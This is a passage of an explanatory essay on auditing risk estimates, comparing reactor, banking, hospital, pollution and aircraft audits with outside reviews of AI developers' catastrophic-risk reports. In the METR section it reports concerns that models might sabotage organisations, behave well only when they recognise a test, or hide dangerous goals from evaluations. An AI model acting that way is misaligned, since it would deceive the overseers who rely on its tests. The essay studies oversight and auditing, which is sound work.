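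One of the technical objections concerned failures with a common cause. Suppose that a reactor has two emergency pumps and that each fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in a million attempts. But if 5% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake, both will fail about once in 20,000 attempts, or 50 times as often. A reviewer can spot an unjustified assumption of independence before any failure occurs.

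The group could not say whether the study's risk estimate was too high or too low. Weak treatment of common causes and possible gaps in the list of accidents would make it too low. Cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation, and too little credit for operators' ability to improvise in an accident, would make it too high. Nobody could measure these errors well enough to add them up. On the American television programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, Lewis said his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

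Reviewers on the industry's side largely agreed with the Lewis group that the study was overconfident, but the two sides did not agree on a better estimate. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the Lewis report with earlier reviews by EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry. It found general agreement and concluded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Unlike the Lewis report, it also gave a direction for the error, estimating that the mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at most about 4 times too low. For a risk of one in 20,000, these factors give a range from one in 240,000 to one in 5,000.

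The NRC responded to the review in a January 1979 statement. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It also agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate, and told its staff not to rely uncritically on the study's absolute figures. The NRC kept using the method and later produced a successor to the study. It had a special committee of American and foreign experts review that work, starting in 1989, because it planned to use the results in its policy on severe accidents.

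The Lewis review identified particular errors, and the regulator changed how it used the estimate. But the review had advantages that a review of an AI developer may lack. The study was public, and seven specialists had more than a year to read it. Reactor parts such as pumps and valves have known failure rates, which gave the reviewers something to check. The regulator was also free to disown an estimate it had helped promote, whereas a company under review might resist doing so.

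### Errors in the analysis and errors in the number

A review like Lewis's would find real faults in developer B's three-factor estimate of the risk from an attack. B multiplied the factors as if they were independent, but a group skilled enough to beat the safeguards is probably better than average at carrying out the attack. B's estimate of a 1% chance that such an attack causes a catastrophe may therefore be too low for the groups that get that far. A reviewer could also reject a confidence interval that reflects only the number of test attempts, and notice whether the summary claims more than the analysis supports.

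A careful reader who knows the subject can see all of these faults. Review is much weaker at catching faults that lie outside the document, such as a doubt nobody wrote down or a danger no expert has thought of. Reviewers also can't settle a choice between equally defensible inputs.

If reviewers miss many flawed analyses but rarely reject sound ones, a rejection is more informative than a pass. Suppose that 50 of 100 analyses are seriously flawed, and that reviewers reject 30 of the flawed ones and 5 of the sound ones. Then 30 of the 35 rejected analyses (86%) are flawed, as are 20 of the 65 that pass (31%). A regulator with these reviewers would have good reason to delay a developer whose analysis was rejected, but much less reason to feel reassured when an analysis passed.

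Developers with a stake in the result make the problem worse. The ammonia teams had no obvious reason to favour a low figure, yet their estimates differed widely even though they used methods their profession accepted. A developer that wanted a low figure could choose among similarly accepted methods, and reviewers would probably need its working files to see that every choice lowered the estimate.

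## Industries where audited methods later met results

Banks estimate the risk of their own loans using methods that supervisors examine, and a lower estimate saves them money. An AI developer under a process audit would face the same temptation to underestimate risk. Borrowers default often enough for researchers to compare the estimates that passed inspection with actual defaults. Researchers have made similar comparisons for American hospitals, which publish how often they follow recommended procedures, and for Indian factories, which have to submit pollution audits.

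### Approved models and actual defaults

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the loss when borrowers fail to repay. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital each loan required. The models estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and loans to riskier borrowers require more capital. Banks would rather hold less capital, so they benefit from low estimates.

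German supervisors examined every model before a bank could use it in this way. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring and managing risk. Afterwards it had to validate the model every year and adjust it if the estimates did not match actual defaults. This was a process audit with some outcome accountability. The audit was very large because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

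In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the 45 German banks that chose this approach. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under approved models and others still under the old rules. The banks reported default estimates for both groups, but only the estimates from approved models affected their capital.

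| Loans from 2008 to 2012 | Approved models | Awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks predicted 18 defaults a year on average for every 1,000 loans under approved models, but between 21 and 30 happened. Behn and colleagues calculate that using the actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

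The two groups of borrowers might have differed, so the researchers also compared estimates that different banks made for the same firm in the same year. A default on one loan usually counts as a default on all of a firm's loans, so the banks were all estimating the same risk. Estimates that affected a bank's capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. If a bank with no capital at stake put a firm's risk at 1%, a bank with capital at stake would typically have reported between 0.71% and 0.78%. A supervisor reading only one bank's file would have no reason to object to 0.75%.

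The recession alone does not seem to explain the shortfall. Banks build their models on past data and tend to predict too few defaults in a downturn, but the same banks' estimates for loans whose models were still awaiting approval were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The approved models also continued to predict too few defaults during the recovery.

Another possibility is that banks first submitted the models that happened to be optimistic, although Behn and colleagues think the supervisors' attention to performance made this difficult. They also found that, among loans under approved models, the underestimation was worst where banks had the most to gain. It was largest for safe borrowers, for whom a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital, and banks short of capital reported lower figures than other banks for the same firm. Even if banks did choose models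 like this, that would itself be a way of shading their estimates, and the supervisors approved the models anyway.

Supervisors judged the models by the estimates for loans awaiting approval, so banks had a reason to make those estimates accurate. Part of the gap may therefore reflect extra care before the examination as well as biased estimates after it.

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans that they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The researchers had to work out these rates from repayment records for a smaller set of loans, but the rates seem to have predicted defaults better than the official estimates did.

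Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers once a model had approval, so an auditor looking for altered figures would probably have found none. But the estimates made in 2010 fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, and say explicitly that they are not describing fraud.

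The models that supervisors approved discriminated better than the others between firms that would default and firms that would not, but they were poorly calibrated. Approval may not have caused the better discrimination, because banks started with the models for which they had the most data. A regulator that checked only whether a developer ranked its risks correctly could also miss the poor calibration, since lowering every estimate by a quarter leaves the ranking unchanged.

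Shading seems to be more limited when banks have less discretion and supervisors have an outside figure to check. The gap between capital requirements and actual losses was greater under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. The underestimation also seemed smaller for firms with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could have compared the two figures, but only 0.1% of the firms had such a rating. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as leverage ratios, which tie a bank's capital to its total assets instead of its own risk estimates. A bank gains nothing under such a rule by reporting a lower risk, but the rule also treats safe and dangerous loans alike.

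### Lower figures when capital runs short

Banks also estimate the risk of the securities they trade, with a figure called value at risk. At the 99% level, this is the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A bank that takes more risk should report a bigger figure, so cautious and reckless banks should exceed their own figures equally often. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so each bank should average 0.63 breaches a quarter.

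Supervisors count each bank's breaches over the past year. A bank with four or fewer faces no penalty. With five or more, it faces closer scrutiny and may need more capital, and with ten or more, its capital requirement for trading risk rises by a third.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.09 breaches a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. An auditor who tested the figures in 2006 would have thought them too cautious, although the average for the whole period was 0.54, which looks like good calibration.

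When a bank's equity dropped by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, more than twice the average number. A bank that has lost capital has a strong reason to report a low risk estimate. Doing so saves capital immediately, while the penalty comes later or not at all, and by then the bank may find it easier to raise money.

The main rival explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the crisis, so they lost capital and their models failed at the same time. The researchers adjusted for conditions that affected all banks in a given quarter and for lasting differences between banks, but this doesn't rule that explanation out. They therefore also compared banks on either side of the penalty threshold. A bank with four breaches has much to lose from a fifth, so it has more reason to be careful than a bank that has already crossed the threshold. Banks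 just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to change that sharply between the fourth breach and the fifth. Still, the sample had only 16 banks and most breaches came in three years, so this comparison probably rests on few cases.

Begley and colleagues also found that the reported figures responded less to recent market swings when a bank's equity was low. This suggests that banks short of capital chose to assume calmer markets. Each assumption could have been defensible by itself, as with developer B, who picked a low value for every uncertain factor.

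Even daily results are a weak check on a bank that modestly understates its risk. If losses follow a bell curve, a bank that cuts its risk figure by about 12% will have losses above that figure on 2% of days instead of 1%. Over 250 trading days, it would still have a 44% chance of four or fewer such breaches, which carry no penalty. A stricter threshold would catch more understatement but also punish more honest banks, and 11% of honest banks would already have five or more breaches in a year through bad luck.

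A developer that badly needs to release a model is in much the same position as a bank short of capital, but the bank faces a penalty within a few quarters, while the developer may never face one.

### Hospital scores and death rates

Hospitals provide evidence on whether process scores can distinguish good performers from bad ones. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, publishes how often hospitals give recommended care. In 2004 it used ten measures, such as whether heart attack patients received aspirin on arrival and pneumonia patients received antibiotics promptly. Clinical studies supported these measures, so a high score should have meant good care.

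In *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*, Werner and Bradlow (2006) compared the scores of 3,657 hospitals with their death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile of the scores had about 5 fewer in-hospital deaths per 1,000 patients than hospitals at the 25th, and 12 fewer deaths within a year. For pneumonia, the difference was between 1 and 5 deaths per 1,000, depending on the period counted. For heart failure, the difference was only 1 or 2 deaths per 1,000, and chance could explain the one-year figure.

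The scores were a weak way to judge hospitals, even though twelve lives in a thousand matter a great deal to the patients. One reason is that a treatment can help patients without creating large differences between hospitals. If one hospital gives aspirin to 95% of its heart attack patients and another gives it to 85%, only one patient in ten gets different care.

Differences between patients might also explain some of the results. A research brief from VA HSR&D, the health research service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, notes that the adjustment for illness relied on administrative records, which may omit some of a patient's other conditions. The scores predicted the quality of care even less well than the figures suggest if low-scoring hospitals treated sicker patients than their records showed, and better if high-scoring hospitals did.

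A later analysis suggests that the scores are a better sign of a hospital's overall quality than they had seemed, but a less useful target for improvement. In *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008) used clinical studies to estimate how much the measured treatments should have affected death rates. For most of the heart attack measures, the actual gap in death rates between high- and low-scoring hospitals was about three times as large. High-scoring hospitals were apparently also better in ways nobody had measured, perhaps because they had more experienced nurses or made diagnoses faster.

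It is therefore unclear how much a hospital would gain by improving its score. A manager who makes sure every patient gets aspirin will save some lives, but this won't make the nurses more experienced. Werner and colleagues raise this as a concern about paying hospitals for high scores. Similarly, in the forecasting tournament, forecasters with good habits were more accurate, but the group rewarded for good habits was not.

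The scores separated hospitals only slightly, even though researchers had shown in tests on patients that the treatments worked. Like the tournament's process score, a checklist for AI risk analysis that lacks such evidence deserves less confidence.

### Who hires the auditor

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, unlike the reviewers discussed so far, had an obvious reason to be lenient. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, based on measurements of air and water pollution in three seasons. Audit teams need technical qualifications and must renew their certificates every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files a false report can lose its certificate.

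Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for it and left the rest under the usual rules. The new system had four parts:

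- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, judged by these rechecks.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the usual rules. The table shows readings for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

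| | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Usual system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the usual system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80% but did not end them, as the last row of the table suggests.

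Auditors recorded less pollution than the unannounced rechecks did. Plants knew the audit date in advance, so they might have run their filters properly only on that day. But most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, and a plant can't easily control its emissions that precisely. Some audit firms also worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than only attracting better ones.

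About six months after the last audits, the plants' emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison plants. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the strongest incentive to cut emissions because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping extreme readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues have evidence that those readings were real.

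The trial cannot show how much each part contributed, because all the plants in the new system got the whole package. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, since reported pollution at these plants jumped when the bonus began at the start of the second year, after falling previously. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could pay its auditor on the side for a good report if there were no rechecks, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they were not assigned at random.

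Only some of these parts would work for an estimate of catastrophe risk. A regulator could assign auditors to AI developers and pay them from a central fund, because neither step requires measurement. The rechecks and the accuracy bonus work only if a second team can measure the same thing and get nearly the same answer as an honest first team. The engineering colleges could do this with a sample of chimney smoke. Two honest teams that estimate the risk of a catastrophe may differ by a factor of a hundred, so a disagreement would not show that either had been lenient. A regulator could still recheck the test results behind an estimate.

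Changing who pays the auditor would still remove an obvious reason for leniency. But the Gujarat trial gives no evidence that this would be enough without rechecks, and the researchers' reasoning suggests it might not be.

### A safety case before a fatal fire

An argument that a complicated machine is safe is less simple than a chimney reading. In Britain, the organisation responsible for such a machine may have to write a safety case, a document that sets out the dangers and explains why they are under control. AI developers' risk reports have a similar purpose.

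On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that it was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

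The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the inquiry quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, a London Review of Books article. It was finished in March 2005, about a year and a half before the fire. The inquiry blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, from Human Factors 101, describes the safety case as an exercise in documentation instead of analysis. This case fits well with Meyer and Rowan's theory that formal procedures can become disconnected from the actual work.

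The Nimrod's thirty quiet years, like the two developers' ten, were weak evidence of safety. A fleet with a 2% yearly chance of a fatal fire has a 55% chance of going thirty years without one. The safety case was supposed to find dangers that had not yet caused an accident, but people who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look hard for them. Staff at an AI company whose systems have never caused a disaster could easily come to write its risk reports with the same assumption of safety.

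Hindsight makes the reviewers look worse than they might have at the time. An investigator who knows that an aircraft caught fire will search for fire hazards and notice the ones that the safety case missed. The safety case's many other errors are harder to excuse, since a careful reader could have found them without an accident. A single disaster also can't show how often bad safety cases pass review, because there are no inquiries into the safety cases of aircraft that land safely.

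The accident does show that time, money and an independent adviser are not enough to ensure a sound safety case. An outsider checking the Nimrod's safety case for these signs of a good process would have found all three.

### Outcomes that test the auditors

Researchers could detect the errors of banks and pollution auditors because they had many results to compare. Suppose banks predict defaults on 1.8% of loans and the true rate is a third higher, at 2.4%. If defaults were independent, about 2,000 loans would make the gap twice the standard error. Defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so a researcher would want more loans than that. The German data included more than 51,000 lending relationships under approved models in 2008 alone.

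If a developer reports a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.01% and the true risk is also a third higher, the same test would need about 360,000 years of results from developers with that level of risk.

Frequent results are not enough to correct errors. German banks received new default figures every year and had a duty to adjust models that did not match them, yet the approved models still predicted too few defaults in 2012. In Gujarat, everyone involved knew that the audits were unreliable, but the regulator mostly gave the reports a routine review. False readings became much rarer only when someone checked a sample of them and the auditors' income depended on what the checks found.

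How quickly an auditor's work can be checked also matters. A pollution auditor's reading could be compared with another within days, and the auditor could earn less the following season if the reading was wrong. A regulator would have no such record of accuracy to use when choosing, paying or dismissing auditors of catastrophe estimates. But developers would soon learn which auditors were lenient, because they could see who had approved their competitors' reports.

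## Audits of AI developers' risk analyses

In October 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a review of a report on catastrophic risk by the AI developer Anthropic. Its reviewers read the argument, saw non-public evidence, and graded each main claim. Two more such reviews followed in 2026. Lawmakers have also begun to require outside checks, most notably in Illinois, where large developers will need an annual audit from 2028. METR's reviews come closest to checking whether the evidence supports the risk estimate. Most of the other arrangements check something easier, such as whether a developer published an estimate or followed its own procedures.

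### Ratings in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and gives its overall estimates of four kinds of catastrophic risk in words.

| Kind of risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging an organisation that relies on them | Very low but not negligible |
| AI models automating scientific research | Very low |
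| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Developers A and B, with yearly risks of 1% and 0.01%, could both have described their risk as "very low". Nobody could calculate a Brier score from that rating, even after a catastrophe.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August the company raised its rating for misalignment risk, the risk that AI systems act on goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings don't show how much the risk increased.

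In the February report, Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. This is a relative increase, which would raise a risk of 1% to 1.5% and a risk of 0.01% to 0.015%, so the figure means little without a starting risk.

Developers have a reasonable case for describing risk in words instead of numbers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a sound method for estimating these probabilities, a company that published a figure of 0.01% would be claiming precision it did not have. But a regulator can't compare "very low" with a limit such as one in a million. Words also make it easier to understate a risk, because a developer that privately believes the risk is 1% can call it "very low" without lying.

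Anthropic's August report gives reviewers more to examine. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and sets out a formal model of the risk from misalignment, but treats automated research and weapons less formally. Reviewers can challenge a formal model one part at a time, as the Lewis group did with the reactor study.

### What the rules ask outsiders to check

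The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to setting a standard for the estimate itself. The Code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk using state-of-the-art methods. They may express the result as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate".

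The Code also requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. The result is one input to a risk estimate, and an evaluator can report it accurately without learning how the developer combined it with other inputs. The EU's AI Office, which receives signatories' reports on their models, is responsible for judging the whole analysis.

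In 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires a true audit. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out the law's main requirements. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. When it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

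The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. According to another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. They judge whether the developer is in "substantial compliance", and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted audit report.

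Suppose developer B promises in its framework to produce a documented risk assessment before each release. B writes one, estimates the risk at 0.01% by choosing a low value for each of five uncertain factors, publishes a summary and files the paperwork. An auditor could correctly find B in substantial compliance. The auditor could object to the 0.01% only if the estimate broke a rule in the law or in B's framework.

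Other parts of the law may do more to discourage B from understating its figure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous channel through which employees can raise concerns. The developer must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates and send its officers and directors quarterly summaries. An analyst could use the channel to report that her manager had told her to lower a factor. Her report could expose an instruction that, like the warnings about Curve Ball, appears nowhere in the file.

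As of July 2026, neither California nor New York required independent audits, so their laws relied on disclosure. In September, California added two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Such rules can improve the choice of auditor, but whether anyone tests the developer's risk estimate depends on what the auditor has to examine.

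| Rules | What outsiders check | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The models' capabilities and behaviour | Inputs to the estimate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance and internal controls, from 2028 | Whether the developer follows the law and its own procedures |
| California and New York, as of July 2026 | No independent audit required | Disclosure alone |

### Grades for the frameworks themselves

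Checking whether a developer follows its framework is of little use if the framework is weak. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise in their frameworks to use outside evaluation "as appropriate", and that OpenAI promises to use it "when available and feasible". An auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, published grades for the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The median grade for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%.

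A low grade means that a company's published framework leaves out much of what the graders looked for, such as a stated limit on acceptable risk. It is a process score for a document describing how the company intends to analyse risk, and doesn't measure the quality of any particular analysis or the accuracy of any estimate. The grade can therefore be too low for a company that does careful work it has never described in public, or too high for one that publishes an excellent framework and ignores it, in the way Meyer and Rowan described.

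The grades are still useful alongside a compliance audit because each covers something the other misses. A company whose framework commits it to very little can pass an Illinois audit easily, and a low grade would give readers a reason to put less weight on that result. But a company could pass the audit, get a high grade and still have misjudged the risk.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

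METR has examined more directly whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. In March 2026, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did the same for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that Opus 4.6 might automate research and so speed up the development of risky technology.

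The reviewers had far more information than the public. For the first review, Anthropic gave them the unredacted report, another internal team's critique of it, sample test data and interviews with key employees. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the work behind it. For the second review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific passages.

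METR graded each major claim on whether the evidence was clearly presented and whether the reasoning supported the claim, then said whether it agreed. In March it fully agreed with Anthropic that five of the eight routes to sabotage added little risk, and "mostly" agreed about the other three. Anthropic's arguments about those three were weaker because they all relied on its tests for dangerous goals. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and METR thought Anthropic had not investigated this enough. Outside researchers had also seen misbehaviour that the tests missed. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the tests.

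The March review also found that access can uncover errors but leave their importance unclear. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at the dangerous task than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

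#### A survey of sixteen employees

The most serious dispute was over a staff survey. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model could work alone had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on 16 employees' answers to argue that the model could not fully automate AI research. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

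The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Three thought the replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then asked those five what they had meant, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up on only the answers that imply more risk can lower the result but can't raise it. METR warned in March that the follow-up might have pressured the five to change their answers. By May it had no reason to think the pressure had been strong, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

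In March METR accepted that all five respondents had changed their answers, but it objected that Anthropic somewhat overstated the result. It also doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. By the May review, METR had learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", and one outside review had missed the mistake. METR could find it only after learning details of the follow-up that the published report left out. It expected Anthropic to correct the text.

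METR also objected to the step from the survey to the conclusion. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research, but progress could speed up greatly before full automation. Suppose coding, running experiments and analysing data take up 90% of the time in a research project. If AI systems did all this work almost instantly, the project would take about a tenth of the time, even if people still chose every question.

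METR agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested the model was not capable enough, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

#### What changed and what did not

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
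|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reviewed | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
| Effect of revisions on METR's list of issues | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed |
| Was the report's own evidence enough? | Yes | METR would have been less confident without weeks of public use | No |
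| Did METR agree with the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of outside evidence |

The reviews led Anthropic to improve its documents by explaining some arguments and adding evidence, but they did not change METR's agreement with the conclusion in any of the three cases. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR may share some of its mistaken assumptions. Three agreements are too few to show which, and no second organisation graded the same reports, so inter-rater reliability can't be measured either.

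The growing reliance on outside evidence is more informative, although the third review covered a different risk from the first two. In October 2025, METR thought the report's evidence was rigorous enough to support its conclusion. Seven months later, it accepted a conclusion but rejected the case for it. A process audit should be able to judge a conclusion separately from the case for it. A regulator told only that METR agreed would have missed that METR rejected the case, which was the more important finding.

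However, METR's grades for individual faults do not separate process from outcome so well. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is likely to affect the key conclusion, and it did not use that grade in any of these three reviews. In May it said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. A process score should not depend on how much the reviewer knows about the model, but the same survey with the same faults could therefore get a worse grade from a reviewer who knew less.

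The public use that METR relied on is a form of outcome evidence. A few weeks without incident provide almost no evidence about whether the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%. They provide more evidence about what a model can do, because many people are trying to get the most out of it and someone would probably report a dramatic new ability. The evidence is weaker for abilities that few users would test or that a model might conceal.

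The terms of the reviews also limited METR's independence. In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication entirely, which METR said was because it was still piloting the review process. Anthropic used its right to redact only once, to have METR reword a minor point about how Opus 4.6 was trained. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. Still, a reviewer who wants to publish has some reason to avoid provoking a veto. METR says it aims to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

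Speed was another limitation. METR's third review began on 6 March and came out on 8 May. In between, Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic rated as riskier than its earlier models. METR's review did not cover that model.

### How far an audit relies on the developer's word

METR could not check everything Anthropic told it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

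| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
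| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The top level is the most relevant to shading, because an auditor at that level could rule out that a developer had invented test results or published an estimate of 0.01% while its internal estimate was 1%. But an estimate can be wrong without any deception, as the disagreements over the ammonia plant showed.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a company changes its model. Readers of METR's May review would then have known when it stopped applying. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat trial supports the concern about payment. Many of the paper's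 authors work for organisations that carry out or promote AI audits, including METR, so they have a stake in the spread of auditing. They also have the most experience of it.

#### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators would depend less on what a developer chooses to send them. The evaluators would typically work in the developer's offices and have much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. The developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request.

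They recommend that the evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. This would be clearly better than giving the developer a general veto. A senior employee would answer for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

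Two pilots have tested parts of this idea. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks examining some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They could not query the model involved or see all the relevant data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

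The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. But a general promise of access does not commit the companies to the detailed terms recommended for reports and redactions.

Access of this kind helps most with claims of fact. In its February report, Anthropic listed filters that block dangerous requests in real time among its protections against biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the August report, such filters had been off for some contractors for eleven months, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on weapons, but even a reviewer who read them closely would have had to check whether the filters were running to discover this.

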